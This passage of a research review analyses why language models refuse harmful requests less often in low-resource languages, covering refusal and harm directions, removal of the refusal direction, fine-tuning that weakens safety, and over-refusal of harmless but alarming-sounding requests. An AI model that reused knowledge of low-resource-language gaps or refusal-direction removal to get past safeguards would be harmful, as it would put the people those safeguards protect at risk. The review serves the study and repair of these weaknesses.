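### Separation and compliance

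Wang and colleagues explain the weaker refusals outside English by poor separation of harmful and harmless activations, which they measured with the silhouette score. For each request, a is the average distance from its activation to the others in its own group, and b is the average distance to those in the other group. The request's score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a harmful request is on average 4 units from the other harmful requests and 6 from the harmless ones, its score is (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33. A language's score is the average over all its requests. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

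On Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova's figures fit this explanation well:

| Language | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Ranked from lowest to highest, the languages in the table have separation ranks of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and compliance ranks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The differences are 4, 2, 0, −3 and −3, and their squares add up to 38. With n = 5 languages:

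ρ = 1 − (6 × 38) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9

The rank correlation would be a perfect −1 if Tajik and Bashkir swapped places in one of the rankings. But with five languages, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 12. Ranking the languages by the amount of text available also gives nearly the same order, so we can't tell from these figures whether separation affects compliance or both depend on how much of a language the model has seen.

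The pattern is much less consistent in the three models that Wang and colleagues tested. Their main comparison gives separation scores for English, German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. The rank correlation between these scores and the compliance rates is −1.0 for Gemma-2-9B but only −0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yoruba accounts for most of the inconsistency. In Llama its separation is 0.317, higher than German's 0.218, although the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is not a reliable measure of the kind of separation that would matter for refusal.

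They have better evidence from an intervention. In six languages, they took harmful requests that a model had answered and shifted the model's activations on them towards its activations on requests it had refused. Compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less in every combination of language and model. This fits their observation that activations for the answered requests lie between those for harmless requests and those for refused ones, so a fairly small shift can be enough to restore refusal. Some samples were tiny, though. Gemma-2-9B had answered only 1.4% of the German requests, or about eight.

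A model can also have a low silhouette score even if it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The score uses distances across all the thousands of entries in an activation, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 units along one direction but vary by 20 units along many others, depending on their topic and length. Measured by overall distance, the two groups would overlap almost completely, so the score would be close to zero. A classifier using only that one direction could still tell them apart, as Aziz and colleagues did in languages where the models seldom refused.

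## Harmful requests that are recognised but not refused

Wang and colleagues argue that models refuse less reliably outside English because they separate harmful from harmless requests poorly, which suggests that they fail to recognise the harm. Aziz and colleagues argue that the models they tested usually recognise the harm but fail to act on it.

A model can in principle recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a direction in models' activations that represents harmfulness and differs from the direction for refusal. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm.

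### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues found that models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The drop was smallest in Gemma-2-9B, from 94.5% to 70.3%, compared with 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83.5% to 32.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they had not simply become erratic.

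To look for recognition inside the models, the researchers used their refusal direction from ten high-resource languages, scaled to length 1. Each request x gets a harm score, which is how far its activation at layer k extends along that direction v:

s(x) = h_k(x) · v

They took the scores from the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). Removing it there nearly ended refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages in Qwen and cut the refusal rate to below 15% in the other two models. So the direction not only separates the two kinds of request but also affects refusal, at least in those languages.

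The study measures separation with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful requests score 5, 3 and 2, and three harmless ones score 4, 1 and 0, the harmful request scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The AUC is then 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so lowering every score by ten points would not change the AUC.

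Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5, including some for languages in which the model seldom refused. However, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. Adding enough of the direction restored many of the missing refusals.

The restored refusal in Khmer shows that the model can refuse in Khmer under intervention. It does not show that the model had recognised the harm, because Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse even harmless requests by adding a refusal direction. A better test would apply the same intervention to harmful and harmless requests and check whether the model then refuses mainly the harmful ones.

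*Decided Upstream, Written Late* ran that test on Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Sarvam-30B therefore seems to have already distinguished the harmful requests from harmless ones, but too weakly to refuse them. Its harm signal in the five Indian languages was about 60% to 67% as strong as in English.

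Some failures in the study by Aziz and colleagues happen after a harmful request has been detected. For Qwen in Amharic, a classifier that read the model's activations flagged 83.6% of harmful requests. The researchers added the direction to every flagged request, yet 52.1% of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused. However, their judge counted garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, and native speakers who read Qwen2.5's Amharic answers for Oppong and colleagues found badly corrupted script. Some of the apparent failures to refuse may therefore reflect an inability to write Amharic.

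### How much of the English signal remains

In terms of harm scores, the retained share that Oppong and colleagues measured is the gap between the harmful and harmless averages in another language, as a fraction of the English gap. These are their full results at layer 16 for literal translations:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
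| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Oppong and colleagues reject a universal refusal direction for these languages, but they suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts without passing them on to whatever produces refusals. This is close to what Aziz and colleagues say. Oppong and colleagues offer thin evidence for it. In the main text, they cite a Swahili answer from Mistral, which offers to find a buyer for stolen goods, as proof that the model understood the request and simply failed to refuse it. But according to the observation printed under the same example, the model failed to understand one Swahili wording and had limited understanding of the other.

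They also estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a stock refusal phrase. The average was about 1%, and the average for Swahili across the three models was 0.2%. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama refused 38.6%. The two studies used different requests, but a gap this large suggests that the list of phrases misses most refusals.

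### A weak signal and a fixed threshold

The same model can have an AUC above 0.85 and a retained share below 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 5. Harmless requests average 0 in every language. Harmful requests average 10 in English and 3 in a low-resource language.

In the low-resource language, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one averages 3, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The difference is positive 98% of the time, so the AUC is 0.98, and a researcher could use the scores to separate the requests almost perfectly. But the model refuses only requests that score at least 5, which is two standard deviations above the harmful average, so it would refuse only about 2% of the harmful requests.

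The same calculation for other averages shows how differently the two measures behave:

| Average harmful score | Retained share | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (English) | 100% | 1.00 | nearly all |
| 7 | 70% | 1.00 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.003% |

Refusals drop sharply as the average for harmful requests falls from 7 to 3, while the AUC hardly changes. Swahili in Llama, at 27%, would be close to the row for 3. A retained share of 10% gives an AUC of only 0.76 here, but that depends on how far apart the English groups are. If harmful English requests averaged 30, 10% of that would still be 3, and the AUC would again be 0.98. The English AUC would be 1.00 in both cases, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

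The example also shows why pushing all requests equally towards refusal can mainly affect the harmful ones. Adding 2.5 to every score in the low-resource language would raise refusals to 69% of harmful requests and 0.6% of harmless ones, which is roughly what happened in Sarvam-30B.

### The negative values

No threshold can reconcile the two studies where the retained share is negative, because a negative share means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal spread, the AUC would then be below 0.5. The studies overlap on Amharic and Swahili in the same versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three of those four combinations have negative shares. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance for all of them.

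The choice of layer may explain some of this, since it greatly affected the Bashkir direction that Ivanova studied. The two studies read activations six layers apart for Llama but only one layer apart for Qwen, so something else is probably responsible in Qwen's case. Aziz and colleagues also used a direction pooled from ten languages, while Oppong and colleagues used only the English direction.

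The harmless texts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, so any difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless sets recurs in each language and can inflate the AUC. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless texts from a different collection for each language or pair of languages, and the Twi collection consisted of parallel English and Twi sentences. Subtracting the average for those sentences from the average for harmful questions partly measures how questions differ from ordinary sentences, which can pull the result away from the English direction even if the model represents harm identically in both languages. The two designs therefore tend to err in opposite directions. Applying the retained-share formula to Aziz and colleagues' translated requests at both layers would show how much of the conflict comes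 from the texts.

### Harm, topic and alarming words

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a general set of everyday tasks, so a high AUC may partly reflect differences in topic rather than recognition of harm.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this objection. They trained a classifier on a model's English activations and applied it to nine other languages. One test set paired harmful instructions with Alpaca tasks. The other was XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on the Alpaca set and 0.53 on XSTest. These are the results for some of the languages:

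| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca set | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya-Expanse-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

For Amharic in Qwen, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.60, so the classifier may have done no better than chance. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that recognition of harmful requests persists in low-resource languages.

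This evidence has several weaknesses. Balani and Panda attribute the drop to the harmless prompts, but the harmful prompts changed too. They also describe both halves of XSTest as safe, which must be a mistake, since it contains 200 unsafe prompts. A small model did the translation, and it could easily lose the meaning of a prompt that depends on two senses of "kill". Balani and Panda answer that prompts translated into Telugu, Arabic or Vietnamese and back matched the original spelling about equally well, while AUC fell by 0.21, 0.04 and 0.02 respectively. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but similar spelling doesn't show that the translations kept the difference between harmful and harmless meanings.

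The classifier was also trained only on English, at the layer that worked best for English. Its failure in Amharic shows that the English pattern did not transfer. The model might still represent harm differently in Amharic, but a refusal mechanism trained on English might be unable to use that representation.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) avoids that problem by training a separate classifier in each of 18 languages. The classifiers had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless rewrites with the same structure and about the same length. In Llama, Qwen and Aya, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in the languages the paper ranks as high- or mid-resource. These include Swahili, in which Qwen complied with 96% of harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards 0.5, or chance level, in the late layers. The paper concludes that the harmfulness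 signal is often present but too weak in languages like Swahili and Hindi, and that it breaks down in the least-resourced languages.

Their pairs control for sentence structure but not for vocabulary. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a letter inciting violence and the second for a letter encouraging peace, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the word for violence. XSTest removes that shortcut, which may be why the Swahili results are worse there.

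Alarming words also cause classifier errors in English. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained classifiers on XSTest and applied them to prompts written by other people. At the default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the new toxic ones. Harm scores can therefore be lower on one set of prompts than on another in the same language, so a lower score in Khmer need not result from poor competence in Khmer.

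### Consequences for the competence hypothesis

If a model's activations don't represent a request as harmful, its failure to refuse is compatible with the competence hypothesis. A model that cannot tell a harmful Amharic request from a harmless one that sounds similar lacks an ability it needs for a well-founded refusal, and more training on Amharic might supply it. If the activations do represent the harm but the model doesn't act on it, the strong form of the hypothesis fails, because safety training has generalized less far than the model's ability to recognise harm.

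The AUC results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model fully understands a share u of the requests and nothing of the rest. The requests it understands would be separated perfectly and the others at random, so the AUC would be u + 0.5 × (1 − u). An AUC of 0.85 would mean that the model understood 70% of the requests, so it should refuse at least 70% as many harmful ones as in English. Qwen refused less than half as many in each of the six low-resource languages. All-or-nothing understanding therefore cannot explain the refusal rate in any of these languages with an AUC near 0.85, unless the AUC mostly reflects topic.

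A subtler version could still be true, because a partly understood request may produce a weaker harm signal. With a fixed threshold for refusal, a modest loss of competence would then cause a sudden loss of refusals, as in the rows between 7 and 3 in the table of invented scores. Competence would still be the underlying cause, but safety would not extend as far as competence.

Neither version explains the results for stronger models in well-resourced languages. Nawal and colleagues found that after four closed models fetched a web page that would help with a harmful request, they gave harmful answers 46.5% of the time in English and 67.2% of the time in Chinese or Hindi. When the comparison was limited to requests for which a model had also fetched the page in English, the rate was 45.2% in English and at least 66.0% in each of the six other languages. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 21.4% in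 English and 48.5% in Chinese, a language it presumably understands well. A failure to act on recognised harm, or a lack of safety training in Chinese, fits those figures better than weak comprehension.

Small models probably often recognise harmful requests without refusing them in languages such as Swahili and Hindi, but in Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu they may recognise little beyond the topic and alarming words. No study has yet measured harm scores only on requests that the model has shown it understands, for instance by summarising them correctly. If those scores were as high as in English, weak comprehension would explain the downward shift, but if they were still low, the problem would be in how the model recognises harm or acts on it.

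## What safety training in one language does to others

To isolate the effect of English safety training on other languages, researchers need training experiments in which they choose the language of the safety data and test the model in others. Comparing finished models isn't enough, because developers rarely say which languages they trained on. If the strong form of the competence hypothesis is right, English safety data should work about as well as safety data in the tested language when the model is highly competent in that language, and neither should help much when it has little competence. Li and colleagues trained models in English to avoid toxic text, and the effect carried over to 17 languages, but refusing harmful requests is a harder test.

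### Translated safety data on Llama 2

Shen and colleagues took Llama-2-7B before any safety training and trained it with machine translations of HH-RLHF, a public English collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse response. The training covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). One version of the model learned to imitate the better responses in all ten languages. A second version then went through reinforcement learning, which makes a response more likely if another model scores it highly. The table compares both versions with Meta's chat version of Llama 2 on harmful requests. As before, the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant responses, and the following rate is the share of responses that are relevant.

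| Version | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. (The paper gives the first figure as 23.0, apparently because the subtraction used the low-resource starting value.) Training on one low-resource language at a time did not help in either group.

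Reinforcement learning, which began from the fine-tuned version, raised the harmful rate by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and 7.4 in the low-resource ones.

About three quarters of the responses in low-resource languages were irrelevant, so the harmful rates for those languages describe only the remaining quarter. Llama-2-7B was barely competent in these languages, and its failure to learn much about safety in them fits every version of the competence hypothesis.

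### Is pretraining the bottleneck?

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups' harmful rates to pretraining, which included too little Hausa or Igbo for the model to benefit from safety examples in those languages. The rates differed by only three points before safety training, so the gap opened during it. They rule out a shortage of low-resource safety examples because the safety data was balanced across languages.

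Although the languages had equal amounts of safety data, machine translation probably garbled more of the Hausa examples than the French ones, which would also weaken the safety training in Hausa. Azime and colleagues raised safety scores in African languages by fine-tuning on data that native speakers had corrected, but their models probably knew the languages better than Llama 2 did, so we can't tell whether better data or better pretraining made the difference.

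Shen and colleagues also tested their explanation by applying the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages and 55.0% in the high-resource ones. Both figures are 2.4 points lower than without the extra pretraining, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. They count this as evidence that more low-resource text helps. But if a lack of such text caused the gap, adding it should have helped the low-resource languages more. They don't report how much text in the five test languages ALMA had seen, so the result is only weak evidence for or against their explanation.

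*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) defends the pretraining explanation and adds an experiment with safety classifiers, which were on average 15.7 points less accurate in 50 English dialects than in standard American English. Fine-tuning on dialect examples reduced the difference to 0.2 points or less, although the classifiers still missed 5.6 to 6.4 points more harmful content in six of the dialects. Lucas and colleagues see the remaining gap as proof that later training cannot fully make up for pretraining. But later training still closed most of the accuracy gap, which suggests it can do much to make up for pretraining, at least where the model already knows the language.

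### How reward models limit learning

The model that scores responses during reinforcement learning is called a reward model. It reads a request and a response and produces one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and for each pair they minimise:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of other response)

σ is again the logistic function. If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.70, and training would correct the reward model more strongly.

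A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. If score differences are about the same size in right and wrong rankings, a reward model with accuracy p pushes the chat model in the right direction with an average strength of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. That is 0.70 at 85% accuracy, 0.26 at 63%, and zero at 50%, where the chat model learns nothing from reinforcement learning.

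Lucas and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation in low-resource languages. They put reward-model accuracy there at 49–50% and conclude that safety training after pretraining is "structurally ineffective". The figure comes from Shen and colleagues, whose reward model scored 49.4% in low-resource languages and 63.3% in high-resource ones. With an additional training technique, it scored 49.9% and 65.9%. The 49–50% range therefore comes from two versions of one reward model, in one experiment with Llama-2-7B. Lucas and colleagues also say that accuracy stays at chance at any model size, which a single experiment at one size can't show. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs replication.

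Even in the original experiment, a reward model accuracy near 50% would explain why reinforcement learning failed to help in Hausa, but not why the harmful rate rose in French and Spanish, where the reward model was right more than half the time. Something else was probably wrong with the reinforcement learning.

Newer reward models transfer far better between languages with plenty of text. For *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each language, using small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. On safety questions in the four other languages, the English-trained reward models were 82.6% to 89.3% accurate. In all eight comparisons, they were more accurate than the reward models trained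 in the test language, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. But on ordinary chat in Chinese, the two English-trained models were 11 and 14 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones.

Hong and colleagues think English works well because training on it disturbs the model's existing representations least. Data quality is a simpler explanation, since the English pairs were originals and the rest were machine translations. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result in summarisation and dialogue, where a reward model from another language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the target language.

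These results don't contradict the 49–50% figure, because none of Hong and colleagues' languages is low-resource. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they did better in higher-resource languages and on better translations. Lucas and colleagues say that a reward model trained only on high-resource data would refute their view if it were as accurate in that test's low-resource languages as in its high-resource ones.

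### Four mixes of European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* varied the languages in the safety data more systematically. It started with chat versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so that they answered most harmful requests. It then retrained them on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, in four mixes drawn from 12 European languages. The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text than Hausa or Igbo. These are the shares of harmful requests that drew harmful answers:

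| Safety data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

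The paper concludes that English examples alone are not enough. This is true of the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. But English examples alone eliminated 87% of the harmful answers in the low-resource languages at 70B and 94% at 8B. The English-only mix had a twelfth as many examples as the full mix, so its smaller size may explain part of its disadvantage. The paper also describes the full mix as the best for both models, although at 8B it had the highest overall rate of harmful answers of the four mixes.

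The larger model's results fit the competence hypothesis less well. It knows the low-resource languages much better, scoring about 61% on a Lithuanian knowledge test against 41% for the smaller model, yet its English safety training carried over less well to other languages. A possible reason is that the smaller model learned to switch languages, and a refusal in English to a Czech request still counts as safe. After English-only training, the share of the smaller model's answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always answered in that language.

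The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, including Lithuanian and Latvian, training on English data left fewer harmful answers than training on the language's own data. Transfer to English was weaker. Latvian data cut harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, but in English only from 74.7% to 35.0%. So safety data in a low-resource language can work, at least for a language with as much text as Latvian and a model newer than Llama 2.

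The experiment may make transfer look easier than it is in practice, for three reasons. Meta had already given these models safety training, and removing one direction may have left much of that training intact for the new training to reactivate. The training and test requests came from the same generator and covered the same 14 kinds of harm. Every preferred answer in the safety data was a refusal, and the tests didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

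General knowledge scores changed by less than one point in all 11 languages tested. Answer quality changed more. In the 8B model, fluency and correctness fell more in the low-resource languages than in the others. The 70B model mostly became more fluent but less correct, and these changes were also largest in the low-resource languages.

### Languages left out of training

A developer can't collect safety data in every language, so it matters whether training on several languages helps with the rest. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B. The researchers used a form of adversarial training that alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely while teaching the model to refuse anyway. They alternated this with ordinary chat examples to preserve the model's other abilities. They trained the multilingual versions on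 English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, but not on Mandarin, Greek or Vietnamese. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers.

| Additional training | English | Mandarin | Greek | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| English only | 7.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Six languages, multilingual chat examples | 2.7% | 5.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
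| Six languages, English chat examples | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Training on six languages and English chat examples helped in all three languages it left out. The version with multilingual chat examples did worse, which Dunca and colleagues blame on poor translations. They also warn that English-only training can make a model less safe in other languages, perhaps because it overfits to English attacks. Overfitting doesn't explain why the results in English got worse, but that change amounts to only two or three responses out of 100 and may be chance.

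The starting rates were also low. Shen and colleagues reported a harmful rate of 35.6% for the same chat model in high-resource languages, about seven times as high as the rates here. The two studies used different requests and graders, and only one left out irrelevant responses, but the difference is larger than most of the effects either study reports. The grader in *MULBERE* was unreliable in Swahili and Amharic, so the near-zero rates in those languages mean little.

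*English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that including a wider range of languages in ordinary post-training improved performance even in languages outside the training data. Miao and colleagues found that safety data in high-resource languages did not reliably change a model's behavior in other languages unless the training also included some text in those other languages.

### Unequal effects on harmless requests

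Safety training can also make answers to harmless requests less useful, and perhaps more so in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four chat models with copies from which the refusal direction had been removed. They used harmless requests that sound dangerous, some of them from XSTest, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A judge model chose the more helpful of the two answers. The "safety cost" in a language is how often it preferred the copy without the refusal direction:

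| Model | English | Average of the other five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 37% | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 39% | +11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 47% | −10 |

The results for only two of the four models, Gemma and Qwen2.5, support Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that safety training consistently has a higher "cost" for people who use languages other than English. Even for those two, "cost" is misleading. Their figures were below 50% in every language, which means that the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version. Safety training was therefore an advantage in every language, though a smaller one outside English.

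Comparing two versions of a model in the same language partly controls for its existing weaknesses in that language. But removing the refusal direction could itself damage some languages more than others. When Yoon and colleagues tested this on ordinary tasks, removal lowered Gemma's scores by 2.5 points in English and 3.0 to 4.8 in the other five languages. That would make the altered copy look worse outside English, hiding some of the extra loss from safety training rather than creating it. On 300 requests that don't sound dangerous, the difference from English shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. On the alarming but harmless requests, it fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. So most of the extra loss seems to come from how these models treat alarming but harmless requests.

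Refusals explain most of this loss of helpfulness only on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the safety-trained models usually answered, but outside English their answers lost more of the practical detail that made the other version helpful. Counting refusals alone would not reveal this. Gemma gave unsafe answers to 3% to 8% of harmful requests in each of the six languages, so by that measure its safety training worked about equally well in all of them.

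As a last check, Yoon and colleagues ran a small training experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B's base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also got 20,000 more ordinary instructions in several languages, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English safety data made answers to alarming but harmless requests less helpful in English but not in the other languages, which suggests that the extra caution mostly stayed in English. This matches the pattern in Qwen3-32B but doesn't reproduce the disadvantage that other languages have in Gemma and Qwen2.5.

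### Raising competence without adding safety data

The most direct way to test the competence hypothesis would be to teach a model more of a language without adding safety examples, then check whether it becomes safer in that language. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) come closest to this in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They trained chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 250,000 web documents in one of seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala. This kind of training can make a model lose its ability to hold a conversation, so they blended the new weights with the original ones. The adapted models consistently did better than the originals on both ordinary tasks and safety tests in the new language.

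The hypothesis predicts this result, but the safety tests covered truthfulness, toxicity and implicit hate speech, not refusals. A model could improve on such tests just by reading the language better. Blending in the original weights may also have restored safety behavior that the new text had weakened.

*Chat Vector* (2023) shows how that can happen. After further pretraining and fine-tuning for Traditional Chinese, Llama 2's chat model answered a harmful request by suggesting illegal methods. The researchers then tried another route. They adapted the base model to Chinese and added the difference between the weights of Meta's chat and base models:

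new weights = adapted base weights + (chat weights − base weights)

The resulting model declined the request. This is a hopeful sign that safety training transfers between languages, because Meta's safety training was presumably mostly in English, while the model had learned much of its Chinese separately. However, the evidence is limited to a few example conversations. *BYOL* (2026), which also merges models to adapt them to low-resource languages, warns that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

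Even harmless training data can change how often a model refuses. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning on benign data in new or invented languages weakened safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after training in every language except Chinese, possibly because the training had damaged it. Changes in compliance did not consistently follow changes in general ability.

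Hawkins and colleagues also note that models usually complied less often in other languages than in English initially, so some of the increase may reflect better command of those languages. Gemma may have complied with more Portuguese requests partly because it had become better at answering them. In that case, more competence would have made it less safe, as in the invented example where useful harm is greatest at moderate competence.

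An experiment could separate the effect of competence from the effect of further training. Researchers would train one copy of a chat model on additional Hausa text and another on the same amount of additional English text, then compare how well each distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Hausa. If the copy trained on Hausa did better, and the Hausa text contained no safety examples, improved competence in Hausa would be the most likely reason.

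## Methods that reuse English and other high-resource representations

If a model detects that a Khmer request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, a developer may be able to fix this without teaching it more Khmer. Several methods reuse what the model has learned from English or other high-resource languages. Some act while the model runs, some edit its weights once, and some add an objective to further training.

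### Repairs while the model runs

The simplest method is to translate each request into English and have the model or a separate filter judge the translation. This needs no access to activations or weights. Liang and colleagues warn that translation can lose or alter the harmful intent, that its errors carry over into later steps, and that it slows the reply. Translation is an obvious baseline for more elaborate methods, but none of the main experiments below includes it.

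Aziz and colleagues leave the request in its own language and adjust the model's activations. Their "few-shot gate" is a small classifier that decides, for each request, whether to push the model towards refusing or away from it. It works in five steps:

1. Compute a refusal direction of length 1 for each of ten high-resource languages.
2. Measure how far a request's activation extends along ten axes that together span these directions. This reduces thousands of entries to ten numbers, z.
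3. Fit a logistic regression, g = w · z + c, which gives harmful requests higher values. The training data are 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per high-resource language, plus 32 of each in the target language.
4. Choose a threshold τ that separates the two groups.
5. During generation, add λ times the shared refusal direction v to the activation if g is above τ. Otherwise remove the activation's component along v.

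The strength λ is the upper quartile of scores for harmful requests in the high-resource languages minus the lower quartile for harmless ones. Suppose a quarter of the harmful requests score above 12 and a quarter of the harmless ones score below 2. Then λ is 10, and a harmful Khmer request that scored 4 moves to 14, well into the range of harmful requests in high-resource languages.

The table gives mean selectivity over six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba):

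| Model | No gate | Gate, high-resource data only | Gate with 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

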